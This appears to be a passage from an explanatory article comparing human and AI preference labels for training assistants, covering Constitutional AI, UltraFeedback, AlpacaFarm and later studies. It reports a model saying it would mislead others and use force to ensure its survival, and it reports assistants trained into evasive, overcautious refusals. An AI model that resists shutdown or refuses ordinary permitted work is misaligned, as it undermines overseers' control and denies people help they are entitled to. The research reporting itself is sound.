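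A difference of a few points is still possible. The human evaluations covered about 2,000 prompts in total, each with three raters, and results varied between rating sessions. One AI-trained summary policy, apparently the same in both experiments, beat the baseline 71% of the time in the main experiment and 67% in the experiment on prompts.

The experiment also used a single, very small model for its policies. A larger model might have benefited from finer distinctions that only one of the two label sources could make. The researchers also used an off-the-shelf language model to help choose the final version of every policy, so AI feedback influenced even the one trained on human labels.

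Noisy human labels may also explain the tie, particularly in dialogue, where Anthropic's researchers agreed with their own crowdworkers only about 63% of the time. This explanation is weaker for summaries, because OpenAI carefully selected and trained those labelers. The researchers who compared the two kinds of labels also tried a third public dataset, Stanford Human Preferences, but neither kind brought a meaningful improvement after they corrected for length.

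### A stronger judge and cleaner human labels

Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison in *RLTHF* on the same kinds of data, with GPT-4o as the judge. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with DPO and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet compare its answers with those of the same model after fine-tuning alone. They mainly wanted to combine human and AI labels, but they also trained models on each source separately.

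| Source of labels | Dialogue: win rate over baseline | Summaries: win rate over baseline |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| People, as collected | 51.0% | 59.4% |
| People, after cleaning | 55.7% | 60.2% |

On summaries, AI labels still tied with human labels when the human labels were used as collected. This is reasonably good evidence because both kinds of labels clearly improved the model, and the test could detect a worse judge, since labels from the smaller GPT-4o mini gave a win rate of only 56.4%.

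The near-tie on dialogue means much less, because neither source improved the model noticeably. One likely reason is that the baseline had already been trained to imitate the answers people preferred. That training also means that even the model trained on GPT-4o's labels had started from human preferences.

Xu and colleagues cleaned the human labels by training a reward model on all of them and then reversing the 25% of dialogue labels and 20% of summary labels that conflicted with its predictions. For dialogue, this raised the win rate by almost 5 points and put human labels clearly ahead of GPT-4o's. The annotators' choices must therefore have contained a useful pattern that individual errors partly hid. At least for dialogue, when AI labels tie with raw human labels, the tie may be due as much to errors in the human labels as to the quality of the AI labels.

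AI labels might be harder to clean in this way. Lambert reports a rule of thumb that human labels have high noise and low bias, while AI labels have low noise and high bias. A reward model can learn to ignore random errors because they are inconsistent, but if a judge keeps making the same error, the reward model learns it too. When Xu and colleagues repeatedly filtered and retrained on GPT-4o mini's dialogue labels without human corrections, accuracy rose only from 75.0% to 75.7% in five rounds. However, they measured accuracy against the cleaned human labels, so the test favoured human labels.

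Which labels train the better assistant can also depend on the training method. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) used labels from a probe, a small classifier applied to a language model's internal activity, on Anthropic's dialogue data. With a training method called IPO, a model trained on the probe's labels beat one trained on 50,000 original human labels 76.2% of the time in a small human evaluation. With DPO, which is more sensitive to wrong labels, the model trained on the original labels did better. This reversal shows that it is risky to rank label sources using only one algorithm, although a probe is different from a prompted judge.

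### Newer data, other languages and expert work

Better AI judges don't agree with individual people much more often than earlier ones did. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) took 155,577 votes from Arena, a public site where visitors compare answers from two models, and had a Gemini model judge the same pairs. The Gemini model agreed with the visitors 68.1% of the time, about the same as PaLM 2 L on helpful dialogue three years earlier. The comparison is loose because the datasets differ, and disagreement among the visitors limits how high any judge could score. Some votes don't reflect a sincere preference, and Arena also supplied 10,000 examples it had flagged as bot or adversarial activity.

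Large collections of human preferences rarely exist outside English, so the two sources often can't be compared in other languages. *SAGA* (2026) avoided the need for human preferences in Danish, Icelandic and Norwegian by using a parser, a program that analyses sentence structure, to pick the more grammatical of two answers. Training on these choices improved grammar across four model families, and native speakers confirmed the gains. This shows that some useful preferences need no human labels, but a parser can't be used to judge whether an answer is helpful or true.

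The evidence that AI labels work as well as human labels is weakest for expert tasks. The summaries and conversations in Google's experiment needed little specialist knowledge, and *RLAIF vs. RLHF* recommends that trained human experts remain the gold standard in fields such as medicine and law. Lambert notes that no study has mapped the balance between human and AI labels across all domains, partly because academic researchers struggle to get high-quality human data.

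### What the same money buys

Google's researchers estimated that an AI label cost less than a tenth as much as a human one. They used GPT-4's prices in 2023, which were $0.03 per 1,000 tokens read and $0.06 per 1,000 tokens written. A summary comparison took 830 tokens of prompt and 61 of reasoning, and the judge had to do it twice to cancel position bias:

$$2 \times \left(830 \times \frac{\$0.03}{1000} + 61 \times \frac{\$0.06}{1000}\right) \approx \$0.06$$

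The price of a human label is based on Google Cloud's annotation service, which charged about $0.11 per 50 words. A post and two summaries averaged 304 words, so each label would cost $0.67. At these prices, labeling all 92,000 summary pairs would cost about $5,500 with AI and $62,000 with people. The estimate excludes the cost of training annotators and setting up the AI judge.

The price gap has since grown. Lambert estimates that a human preference label costs from $1 to more than $10 and an AI label less than one cent, so the human label costs at least 100 times as much. Lambert also expects buyers to throw out some of the labels they pay for because of poor quality, especially in the early batches of a contract.

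AI labels cost so much less than human ones that comparing equal numbers of each hides most of AI's practical advantage. Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Synthetic?*, therefore compared human and AI-generated preference data at equal dollar budgets. They trained several families of base models on each and tested them on helpfulness and summarisation. Models trained on only $200 to $400 of AI-generated data reached high win rates. On helpfulness, human data needed about 100 times the budget to catch up, and on summarisation it did not catch up at any budget they tested.

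Much of this advantage probably comes from quantity. At Lambert's prices, $200 buys more than 20,000 AI labels but at most 200 human ones, far fewer than the roughly 2,000 that reward models needed to do much better than chance in OpenAI's over-optimisation experiments. If human labels cost 100 times as much as AI labels, a budget 100 times larger buys about as many human labels as the smaller budget buys AI labels. The helpfulness result would then fit Google's finding that an AI label is worth about as much as a human one. The summarisation result looks more favourable to AI labels than Google's, which was a tie.

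Banerjee and colleagues also found that models trained on one widely used source of human preferences were much worse than models trained on another. The gap remained after they removed duplicates and restricted the data to the relevant domain. Whether AI labels appear better can therefore depend on which human dataset they are compared with, and AI labels that match an average public dataset may not match the best human labels a developer could buy.

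## What does a written constitution replace, and what does it leave to people?

In 2022, Anthropic used a written constitution to train an assistant to avoid harm, without any human labels showing which answers were harmful. The constitution replaced only those labels. People still wrote the principles, compared answers for helpfulness and tested the finished models. Crowdworkers judged the new assistant less harmful than one trained on human harmlessness labels, but they had followed different instructions from the workers who supplied those labels, so the comparison wasn't quite fair.

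### One request, followed through both stages

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) starts with a model trained only on human helpfulness labels, which often went along with harmful requests. In one example, a user asks for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends an invented app called VeryEasyHack.

The model then receives a prewritten instruction to identify ways its answer is harmful, unethical or illegal. It writes that hacking into someone's wifi invades their privacy and may be illegal. After another instruction to rewrite the answer without the harmful content, it strongly advises against the hacking and warns of legal trouble.

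Each principle consists of a request for a critique and a matching request for a revision. The researchers wrote 16 principles, many of them similar, and picked one at random for each round of criticism. Each harmful request went through four rounds. They then fine-tuned a base model on the original requests paired with the revised answers, so that it learned to give the better answer straight away. To keep the new model helpful, they also trained it on the first model's answers to ordinary requests.

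The second stage is RLHF with a model supplying some of the labels. The fine-tuned model writes two answers to the wifi question, and a judge model receives the question, both answers and one of 16 further principles. One of these is to choose the response that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely ...". The judge's probabilities become the label, as in Google's later experiment. The researchers combined these AI labels with human helpfulness labels, trained a single reward model on the mixture and used it to train the fine-tuned model further.

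This judge was a base model with a few worked examples in its prompt, so it had not been trained on human preference labels. The researchers also tried the helpful RLHF model as the judge and had it reason step by step before choosing. Its reasoning usually settled on one answer, which pushed the probabilities close to 0% or 100%, and policies trained on these labels gave more extreme responses. Limiting the probabilities to between 40% and 60% helped more than limiting them to between 20% and 80%. With the tighter limit, even the most confident label corresponded to a gap of only 0.4 points between the two scores.

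### How much the wording mattered

The critiques were often inaccurate. In one example from Bai and colleagues, a user asked how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught. The first revision already advised against theft and mentioned food banks. The next critique described that answer as perfect. In the last one, the complaint was that talk of illegality might be too intense for young children, although nothing in the request suggested that a child was asking.

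The first revision usually removed most of the harmful content. When the researchers skipped the critique and asked for a revision directly, small models did worse but large ones did about as well.

Adding principles didn't make the revised answers score as more harmless either. The researchers valued a longer list because it made the answers more varied, which helps reinforcement learning, and made the reward model more robust. The principles seem to have brought out a notion of harm that the model had already learned in its original training, much as the few-shot prompt brought out abilities that GPT-3 already had.

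The harmlessness scores in these tests came from a reward model trained on earlier human labels. So the researchers still relied on human harmlessness labels to check their progress, even though they trained the new assistant without any.

### What people still supplied

Bai and colleagues describe the method as using about ten principles, where RLHF typically uses tens of thousands of human labels. They wrote 32 principles across both stages, and the rest of the project still took a great deal of human work.

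| Ingredient | From people | From models |
|---|---|---|
| Principles | 16 for each stage | none |
| Harmful requests for the first stage | 42,496 | 140,335 |
| Harmlessness comparisons for the reward model | none | 182,831 |
| Helpfulness comparisons for the reward model | 135,296 | none |
| Extra prompts for reinforcement learning | none | 965,442 |
| Comparisons in the final evaluation | 18,409 | none |

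People therefore made 43% of the comparisons that trained the reward model. Crowdworkers wrote some of the harmful requests during red teaming, in which they try to bait a model into saying something harmful, and a model wrote the rest by imitating examples. Human preferences also shaped the model that wrote the first answers, critiques and revisions, because it had learned to be helpful through RLHF. The researchers expected extensive prompting could make a base model helpful without human feedback, but they left that for later work.

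Human labelers also follow written instructions. A constitution replaces the person who reads the instructions and applies them to each pair of answers, but people still have to decide what the instructions should be.

A written constitution lets developers change their minds at little cost. After too much training, the constitutional assistant became overly harsh with some users and added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". The researchers rewrote some principles to discourage accusatory or overreactive answers, and the responses seemed to improve. They would have had to brief workers again and pay for new labels to correct a human dataset in the same way.

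A list of 32 short principles is also easier to inspect than tens of thousands of labels, which nobody can read and summarize. But people can't tell from reading the principles how a model will apply them.

### What the crowdworkers preferred

In the final evaluation, crowdworkers held conversations in which two models answered each message, and they chose the more helpful or more harmless reply. Anthropic collected 10,274 helpfulness comparisons and 8,135 harmlessness comparisons across 24 versions of its models and converted them into Elo scores.

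The assistant trained on AI harmlessness labels was significantly more harmless than both RLHF models, one trained only for helpfulness and the other on human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness. It lost little helpfulness, and was less harmful than they were at any given level of helpfulness. When the judge reasoned before choosing, the assistant became slightly more harmless and slightly less helpful.

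After only the first stage, which used critiques and revisions, the model was less harmless than the one trained on human harmlessness labels. Adding the second stage, which used AI comparisons and reinforcement learning, made it more harmless than that model.

The experiment is less controlled than Google's later one, which changed only the source of the labels. Anthropic's RLHF models began reinforcement learning as base models, while the constitutional ones had already gone through the first stage. The behavior that the human labels had rewarded is a more serious problem.

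### Labels that rewarded evasion

In its earlier work, Anthropic asked crowdworkers which answer was more harmless. "I can't answer that" harms nobody, so workers tended to reward it, and the assistant learned to say it. It often refused controversial questions, and after one objectionable message it could remain evasive for the rest of the conversation. Bai and colleagues suggest that the evasiveness may also have arisen because workers picked the more harmful reply at each turn. Such labels show a model what to avoid but give it little information about what a good answer would be.

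Anthropic changed the instructions for the 2022 evaluation so that, when two replies were equally harmless, workers had to prefer the one that engaged with the request and explained its objections. But the reward model trained on human harmlessness labels still used the old data, so the rival assistant was judged by a standard it hadn't been trained to meet. The evaluation also used different workers, from the labeling company Surge AI, while the older labels came mainly from Upwork and Amazon Mechanical Turk.

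The change clearly affected the scores. The harmlessness Elo of the assistant trained on human harmlessness labels fell in the later stages of training, and the researchers suspected that it was becoming increasingly evasive. They also used a model trained on crowdworkers' ratings to score the harmfulness of whole conversations from 0 to 4, with no rule against evasion. By that measure, the same assistant became steadily less harmful.

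Some of the constitutional assistant's lead therefore came from a better definition of a good answer, which Anthropic could also have given to human labelers. Training a model on human labels collected under the new instructions would have shown how much of the lead remained, but the researchers did not do this. Their result is better evidence that AI labels can work than that they work better than human labels.

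### AI judges against a reward model trained on human labels

Bai and colleagues also tested, separately from any training, how well models could judge answers. They used 438 pairs in which one answer was more helpful, honest or harmless than the other. About half came from an older set on which models already scored well over 90%, so the researchers wrote 217 harder pairs, mostly about subtle kinds of harm.

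A reward model trained on several hundred thousand human labels scored both answers in each pair. Language models without that training judged the same pairs as multiple-choice questions. Reasoning step by step made the larger ones considerably more accurate, and averaging over five separate lines of reasoning improved accuracy a little further. At 52 billion parameters, the largest size tested, their accuracy approached the reward model's, and the trend suggested that larger models would match it.

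Anthropic's researchers wrote the questions and decided which answers were right, so the test measured agreement with their judgment. In some of the new pairs, they favoured an engaged answer over an evasive one, which probably put the reward model at a disadvantage if its training labels had rewarded evasion.

*Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (Kundu, Bai and colleagues, 2023) used models of 175 billion parameters and 500 pairs of answers in which four crowdworkers had independently agreed on the more harmless answer. A reward model trained only on AI labels picked that answer more often than one of the same size trained on human helpfulness and harmlessness labels. Requiring four people to agree removes most of the debatable pairs, so this result applies to fairly clear cases of harm.

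### One principle or many?

The AI labels in that experiment came from a very short constitution, roughly "do what's best for humanity". Kundu and colleagues wanted to know whether a model needs a list of specific principles. They wrote nine versions of the same idea and drew one at random for each comparison. In one version, the question was which response somebody who deeply loves humanity would prefer.

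They compared this with a constitution aimed at five traits: stated desires for power, self-preservation and self-replication, a tendency to seek risk, and an insistence on having its own identity. The constitution had four principles for each trait. The researchers chose these traits as examples, without claiming they were the most important, and warned that human feedback may not prevent such subtle problems. When they asked a model trained only on human helpfulness feedback how it would protect something essential to its survival, it answered that it would keep the thing secret, mislead others and use force if necessary.

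Crowdworkers who compare everyday answers presumably see few questions like that. With a constitution, the researchers could have one model write thousands of such questions and another judge the answers, without new human labels. The resulting reward model was much better at spotting these traits than reward models trained on human feedback. Written principles can cover situations too rare to appear often in ordinary preference data, a benefit that has little to do with saving money.

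The general principle did nearly as well as the specific ones on several traits. It did worse on statements about self-identity, where the reward model chose the harmless answer only about 60% of the time. The researchers thought this might be because the trait is only loosely connected to the good of humanity. The general principle worked well on these traits only at 175 billion parameters, after improving sharply from 52 billion, so a short constitution evidently needs a capable model to work out what it implies.

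A single general principle, such as "do what's best for humanity", leaves more of the decisions to the model than a list of 32 principles does. Kundu and colleagues call this a potentially huge problem, because the model's interpretation will depend on the culture, language and period of the text it learned from. The single principle is easier to read than the list, but it gives a reader less idea of what the model will do.

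### Training without human helpfulness labels

Kundu and colleagues then trained three assistants that differed only in their reward models. All three used the same training prompts and started from the same model, which had received some training on human helpfulness labels. Crowdworkers judged the results.

| Data for the reward model | Helpfulness during training | Harmlessness during training |
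|---|---|---|
| 97,706 AI labels using the general principle | fell steadily | matched the standard version at first, then fell |
| The same, plus 97,706 human helpfulness labels | rose | rose, almost to the level of the standard version |
| Standard version: 97,706 AI labels using the 2022 principles, plus 97,706 human helpfulness labels | about equal to the row above | slightly higher than the row above |

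The assistant trained without human helpfulness labels became evasive. When the researchers asked it the question about survival, it said it was not designed to advise on complex ethical or strategic matters and recommended human experts. The version trained with those labels answered directly that it would not deceive or harm anyone just to survive.

The prompts help explain the decline. Half of them were ordinary requests for help, but the first reward model had never been trained on comparisons of how helpful two answers were, so it hadn't been taught to score a useful reply above a cautious one. The assistant lost helpfulness it had gained earlier from human labels, so the benefit of such labels can be lost when later training doesn't reward the same behaviour.

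AI labels also produced evasiveness when they covered avoiding harm but not being useful, so the problem is not specific to human labelers. It was still easy to miss, because the evasive assistant appeared to be the most harmless of the three on the 0-to-4 harmfulness scale.

The experiment shows that training needs some signal for helpfulness, but it doesn't show that people have to supply it. The researchers didn't try replacing the human helpfulness labels with AI ones. Google's results for helpful dialogue suggest that AI labels might have worked about as well.

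### From a list to a long explanation

Anthropic never used the 2022 research principles as Claude's constitution. It said in a policy memo that its commercial model had a different set (Anthropic, 2023). That set was also a list of standalone principles, and in January 2026 the company replaced it with a much longer document of more than 35,000 tokens (Willison, 2026, *Claude's new constitution*).

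According to Willison, in late 2025, before the constitution was published, a user named Richard Weiss persuaded Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce a long description of its own values that was not in the instructions it received at the start of a chat. Amanda Askell of Anthropic confirmed that the text was part of Claude's training. Claude now also learns the document itself, whereas in 2022 models consulted a principle while they revised or judged answers, and the final assistant learned from the results.

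Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) mostly explain reasons in *Claude's Constitution* instead of laying down rules. They argue that a narrow rule can have broad, unwanted effects. If Claude learned always to recommend professional help when a conversation turned emotional, even when this didn't help the person, it might come to see itself as caring more about protecting itself than about the people it talks to. They keep a few absolute prohibitions, such as one on helping with a biological weapons attack, for cases where a mistake would do too much harm.

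This combination fits the 2023 conclusion that general and specific principles are both useful. The document also addresses the old problem of evasiveness. Askell and colleagues write that unhelpfulness is never trivially "safe" and that excessive caution is as real a risk as harm.

People no longer do all of the writing themselves. Askell wrote most of the text, but several Claude models commented on drafts and in many cases wrote first versions of passages. People at Anthropic decided what to keep.

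### The present mix of human and AI feedback

In its post announcing the new constitution, Anthropic wrote that Claude uses the document to produce several kinds of training data, including rankings of possible answers and answers that fit the constitution's values. The answers can serve as demonstrations and the rankings as AI preference labels, so both parts of the 2022 method survive in some form. The new constitution also discusses helpfulness at length, so AI could label helpfulness too, which the 2022 experiment left to people. Anthropic doesn't disclose how much of that labeling AI now does.

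People still compare answers. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) says the models were trained towards the values in the constitution, and that paid workers help improve the company's models through "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing". The *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) makes both statements too.

Anthropic's disclosure form for Claude Opus 5, *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), lists preference data among the material for reinforcement learning but doesn't specify whether people or models expressed the preferences. It also lists synthetic data from language models, data from employees' use of internal models, and chats that users share by pressing the feedback buttons or otherwise allow Anthropic to use.

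None of these documents gives quantities, so we can't tell what share of Claude's preference labels comes from people. "Preference selection" might refer partly to testing finished models. But Anthropic still pays for human comparisons four years after showing how to replace some of them with AI rankings, which suggests that it doesn't regard those rankings as a complete substitute.

The constitution is now also used in evaluation, which in 2022 depended mainly on crowdworkers. An automated audit scored how well Claude Opus 5 adhered to the constitution, and Anthropic reports that it did particularly well. But if the same document guides both training and scoring, a high score mainly shows that the model has learned what Anthropic wrote. It can't show whether Anthropic wrote the right things or whether users like the answers.

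Other tests measure harmful answers and needless refusals separately, which makes it harder for a model to score well by being evasive. They also show that helpfulness and harmlessness still conflict. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 rarely refused harmless requests about sensitive topics, but gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models.

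## When AI feedback helps, is it the labels or the stronger model behind them?

In many open training recipes, the AI judge is a stronger model than the one that wrote the demonstrations. If its labels improve an assistant, the gain may come from using a stronger model rather than from comparing answers. A 2024 experiment supported this explanation: models trained to imitate the judge's own answers did as well as those trained on its labels, or better. But in 2025, other researchers improved a model with preference pairs that no stronger model had written or judged. The labels recorded only which of two small models had produced each answer.

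### How GPT-4's labels became standard

The UltraFeedback dataset, released in 2023, made AI labels popular. GPT-4 scored answers from 17 language models, and a high-scoring and a lower-scoring answer to the same prompt form a preference pair. In *Synthetic Data & Distillation*, Lambert calls it the first prominent synthetic preference dataset and credits it with starting the spread of DPO.

The AI labels did reflect human preferences. *UltraFeedback* (2023) reports that a 13-billion-parameter reward model trained only on these labels agreed with people's choices 66.8% of the time, averaged over four benchmarks. That was over 6 points better than earlier open reward models, and adding other open datasets to the training data raised agreement by another 3 to 4 points.

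Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter open chat model from the same year, was one of the best-known models trained on UltraFeedback. It first learned to imitate conversations written by GPT-3.5 and then learned from GPT-4's labels through DPO. UltraFeedback is still in use. *PLC-DPO* (2026), which studies how to train on faulty labels, runs its main experiments on it.

Zephyr followed a typical recipe, training first on demonstrations from GPT-3.5 and then on judgments from GPT-4. An improvement in the second stage could therefore mean that comparisons provide information that demonstrations can't, or just that GPT-4 was better than GPT-3.5.

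### The same prompts with a better teacher

Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, tested the two explanations by changing the teacher, the model that writes the demonstrations. They had GPT-4 and Claude answer about 46,000 prompts from ShareGPT, a popular dataset whose original answers came from GPT-3.5.

They then trained several base models, including versions of Llama, Mistral and Yi, in two ways. In the imitation runs, a base model learned from a teacher's answers to all the prompts. In the feedback runs, it learned from a teacher's answers to a tenth of the prompts, and GPT-4 or Claude labeled pairs of answers to the rest for DPO. A tenth was reasonable because more demonstrations had barely improved a 7-billion-parameter Llama. Each pair had one answer from the teacher and one from the model being trained, which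 worked better than two answers from the model.

When models learned by imitating GPT-3.5, adding feedback from GPT-4 raised most of their win rates by more than 10 percentage points. But for every base model, imitating GPT-4's answers instead worked at least as well. When GPT-4 both wrote the demonstrations and labeled the pairs, its labels added little or nothing to imitation alone.

Sharma and colleagues concluded that AI feedback clearly beats imitation only if the judge is more capable than the teacher and the base model is strong enough to benefit. The second condition comes mainly from the 7-billion-parameter Llama, which gained much less from GPT-4's labels than the others did. To see whether its own poor answers were to blame, the researchers swapped training pairs between it and Mistral 7B:

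| Model in training | Win rate with Llama's pairs | Win rate with Mistral's pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | 45.0% | 47.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 68.5% | 71.1% |

The choice of base model mattered about nine times as much as whose answers the pairs contained.

### Why imitation did so well

To explain the result, the researchers built a toy problem with 100 possible answers, ranked by quality. The teacher's answers clustered around the 80th percentile and the student's around the 40th. One policy imitated 500,000 of the teacher's answers, while another started from the student and learned from labels on 500,000 pairs of the student's own answers. In such a problem, the best policy for a learned score r is:

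$$\pi_{\text{new}}(a) \propto \pi_{\text{student}}(a)\, e^{r(a)/\beta}$$

Feedback therefore multiplies the student's probability of giving an answer by a factor that grows with the answer's score. An answer the student almost never gives stays rare even after a large boost. A smaller β would boost it more but also make over-optimisation more likely. The policy trained on labels improved on the student but did worse on average than the one that copied the teacher.

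This explanation fits the toy problem better than the main experiment. When GPT-4 was the teacher, every training pair included one of its answers, so the data had plenty of good ones. The labels may have added little there because GPT-4 presumably preferred its own answer to the small model's most of the time, and such labels mostly repeat what the demonstrations already show.

The evaluation is also flawed because the same model, with the same prompt, labelled the training pairs and judged the final answers. This should have favoured AI feedback, because DPO trained the models toward the preferences that the test measured. Imitation's success is more impressive as a result. But the setup could also have favoured imitation. Lambert notes that models tend to rate their own answers above those of other models, and a model that has copied GPT-4 will sound like GPT-4. Without human raters, we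 can't tell which bias was larger.

In Google's experiment, AI labels improved a small model's summaries even when the judge was no bigger than the model being trained, so the gap between teacher and judge can't explain every success of AI labels.

### People find comparing easier than writing

Sharma and colleagues warn against concluding that more human demonstrations could have replaced human preference labels, because people, unlike GPT-4, often can't or won't write answers as good as the ones they prefer. Preference labels can train a model to give those better answers, which fits InstructGPT's lead over the version trained on demonstrations alone.

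For a language model, writing may be the cheaper task. At the GPT-4 prices in Google's 2023 estimate, writing a token cost twice as much as reading one. If a prompt has P tokens and each answer has L, reading the prompt and two answers costs the same as reading the prompt and writing one answer:

$$\$0.03 \times (P + 2L) = \$0.03 \times P + \$0.06 \times L \quad \text{(per 1,000 tokens)}$$

The judge must also read its instructions, and it often has to reason about the answers and then compare them again in reverse order. All of this makes a label more expensive than a demonstration, although the label could be cheaper with a model that has a larger gap between its reading and writing prices.

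Lambert writes that, cost aside, stronger models now produce better demonstrations than most people can provide at scale, except for some of the hardest reasoning problems. A new assistant trained on these demonstrations therefore starts much closer to the answers people like, leaving less to correct with preference labels of any kind.

### Testing training methods on simulated people

Researchers could use AI labels to choose a training method for human labels, even if AI labels don't train the best assistant. *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) tested this by running each method twice, starting from the same 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model fine-tuned on 10,000 demonstrations. One run used AI-simulated labels and evaluators, and the other used people for both.

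The two rankings of methods had a Spearman correlation of 0.98, where 1 means exactly the same order. Some entries were existing models that the researchers hadn't trained, so only their evaluation differed between the two rankings. Without those models, the correlation was 0.94.

Getting this match required adding noise to the AI labels. A single GPT-4 prompt agreed with people 65% of the time, almost as often as people agreed with one another (66%). But its choices varied less than people's did, and experiments that used it could lead to different conclusions from those that used human labels, especially about over-optimisation. Dubois and colleagues therefore built 13 simulated annotators from different models and prompts, then reversed a random 25% of their labels. A thousand of these labels cost $6, about a fiftieth of the price of human ones.

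For choosing a training method, much of the difference between GPT-4's labels and human labels was noise. The experiment doesn't show that the two sources train equally good assistants, because different judges scored the two sets of models. The best training method raised the win rate against an OpenAI model from 44% to 55%, but the experiment also doesn't show how much the models would have improved with better demonstrations. The demonstrations came from Alpaca, which Sharma and colleagues list among the datasets written by weaker GPT-3.5 models.

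### Labels that record only who wrote the answer

In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) did not use a judge. They started from the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model after it had been trained on demonstrations but not yet on preference pairs. In Tülu 3's original recipe, strong models, some with over 70 billion parameters, answered 271,000 prompts, and GPT-4o scored the answers at a cost of about $10,000.

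The researchers instead had two small Qwen 2.5 models, with 3 and 1.5 billion parameters, answer the same prompts. They always labeled the larger model's answer as better, without checking. The larger Qwen averaged 57.5 across 11 benchmarks, and the Tülu model they wanted to improve averaged 57.2, so Tülu had little to gain by imitating Qwen.

| Preference pairs | How the winner was chosen | Average score after DPO |
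|---|---|---|
| None | – | 57.2 |
| Qwen 3B and Qwen 1.5B | The larger model's answer always wins | 63.4 |
| The same pairs | GPT-4o judges | 62.9 |
| Original Tülu 3 pairs | GPT-4o judges | 63.0 |

The crude labels worked as well as GPT-4o's. The two disagreed on 19.5% of the pairs, so they were far from interchangeable. A choice between two answers carries at most one bit of information, and if we know which model wrote each answer, the amount of GPT-4o's choice that remains unknown is:

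$$-0.805\log_2 0.805 - 0.195\log_2 0.195 \approx 0.71 \text{ bits}$$

GPT-4o's labels therefore contained a good deal of information that the size rule couldn't predict, but it did not raise the average score. It may have helped on particular tasks. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, GPT-4o's labels led to a score of 62.4, compared with 57.7 for the size rule.

### How two weak answers can improve a stronger model

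A small experiment in the same paper shows why the difference between two paired answers can matter more than the quality of either one. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model averaged 5.9 bold headings per answer. After fine-tuning on answers with three headings, it averaged 4.4. When the researchers used DPO to train it to prefer answers with three headings over answers with two, the average rose to 81.1, and nearly every word became a heading. Reversing the preference gave an average of 1.1, and training on pairs with equal numbers of headings left the original average almost unchanged.

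Imitation moves a model toward an example, while preference training moves it in the direction from the worse answer to the better one. Preference training can move the model well past both answers, which is useful if the direction is right and harmful if the model goes too far.

Geng and colleagues also proved a version of this for a simple linear classifier. A student model learns to prefer the answers of a better teacher, with parameters θ_c, to those of a worse one, with parameters θ_r. The average training step then points along:

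$$\frac{\theta_c}{\lVert\theta_c\rVert} - \frac{\theta_r}{\lVert\theta_r\rVert}$$

The difference between the two teachers points partly toward the correct parameters whenever the first teacher is more accurate, even if both are poor. With many parameters, the teachers' remaining errors rarely line up with the student's. In one example, teachers that are 70% and 60% accurate can improve a student that is already 80% accurate. With more than 2,000 parameters, at least 90% of such teacher pairs improve the student.

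These results seem to contradict the finding that imitation works as well as feedback. In the Tülu experiments, DPO on pairs whose better answers came from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model even beat imitation of a 72-billion-parameter one. This is probably because the starting model had already learned from strong demonstrations, some by GPT-4o, so further imitation added little. Preference pairs can therefore help without a stronger model at that stage, but this experiment doesn't show that they could replace the earlier demonstrations.

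The paired answers still have to differ enough in quality. When the researchers tried all 21 pairings of seven Qwen models, performance rose with the difference in quality until it reached about 0.55 points on GPT-4o's five-point scale, then levelled off. Pairing the 72-billion-parameter model with the 14- or 32-billion one made the Tülu model worse. DPO made both answers in those pairs less likely. The researchers suspect this taught the model to avoid good behaviour, because even the rejected answers were much better than its own.

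Model size can also be a poor guide to which answer is better. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen was easier to trick into harmful answers than the 1.5-billion one. After training on pairs of their answers, the Tülu model's average score for resisting such tricks fell from 90.1 to 74.7, compared with 79.1 after training on the original pairs. A judge that considered safety could have reversed the labels that favored the less safe answer. The main tests also covered mathematics, knowledge and instructions, with no human raters, so they are weak evidence of whether people would notice the missing judgment in tone or tact.

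### How reliable are the labels in popular datasets?

*When Data Is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) checked five open preference datasets with a separate reward model. In four of them, including UltraFeedback and the pairs used for Tülu 3, the reward model scored the preferred answer higher only 70% to 80% of the time. Agreement was higher in the fifth, a dataset of computer code, where one answer often had an obvious fault.

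Many of the disputed pairs were probably close to ties. According to Djuhera and colleagues, GPT-4 often gave both answers in an UltraFeedback pair the same score, and people agreed with the dataset's labels only 59% to 68% of the time. The reward model disagreed about as often with HelpSteer's human ratings, so the problem isn't limited to AI labels.

The researchers then removed the disputed pairs and trained two models, based on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on the rest of each dataset. For all ten combinations of model and dataset, the average score on 14 benchmarks was about 0.5 to 1.5 points higher than with all the pairs. On UltraFeedback, DPO raised the Llama model's score from 50.1 to 51.4 with all the pairs and to 52.9 without the disputed ones, so removing them more than doubled the gain.

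The reward model's disagreement with a label doesn't prove the label is wrong, since the reward model makes mistakes too. Filtering also passes on some of the reward model's own preferences, which may explain part of the gain. But removing training data would not normally help, which suggests that many of the removed labels were wrong or close to meaningless.

The choice of prompts also mattered. Djuhera and colleagues selected 190,000 pairs from the five datasets by prompt quality, task type and the reward model's agreement with the label. This mixture was 30% smaller than the Tülu 3 dataset, but the Llama model trained on it scored 56.0, compared with 54.0 when trained on Tülu 3's pairs. Selecting only by agreement with the label gave 51.7, and selecting only by the other two criteria gave 52.9.

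These results can be reconciled with the success of the size rule. The Qwen pairs added about six points, while replacing a fifth of their labels changed the average by half a point. Removing disputed labels from other datasets changed it by up to a point and a half. Individual labels can be quite unreliable if, on average, the labels move the model in a useful direction, so most of the benefit depends on which answers developers pair.

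### Passing on a model's knowledge without labels

If the main aim is to transfer a stronger model's abilities, a preference label is an inefficient way to do it, because the judge reads two whole answers and returns a single choice. Lambert describes a more direct method, on-policy distillation, which developers have used for recent models such as Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The student writes an answer, and the teacher calculates how likely it would have been to write each token. The training signal for a token is:

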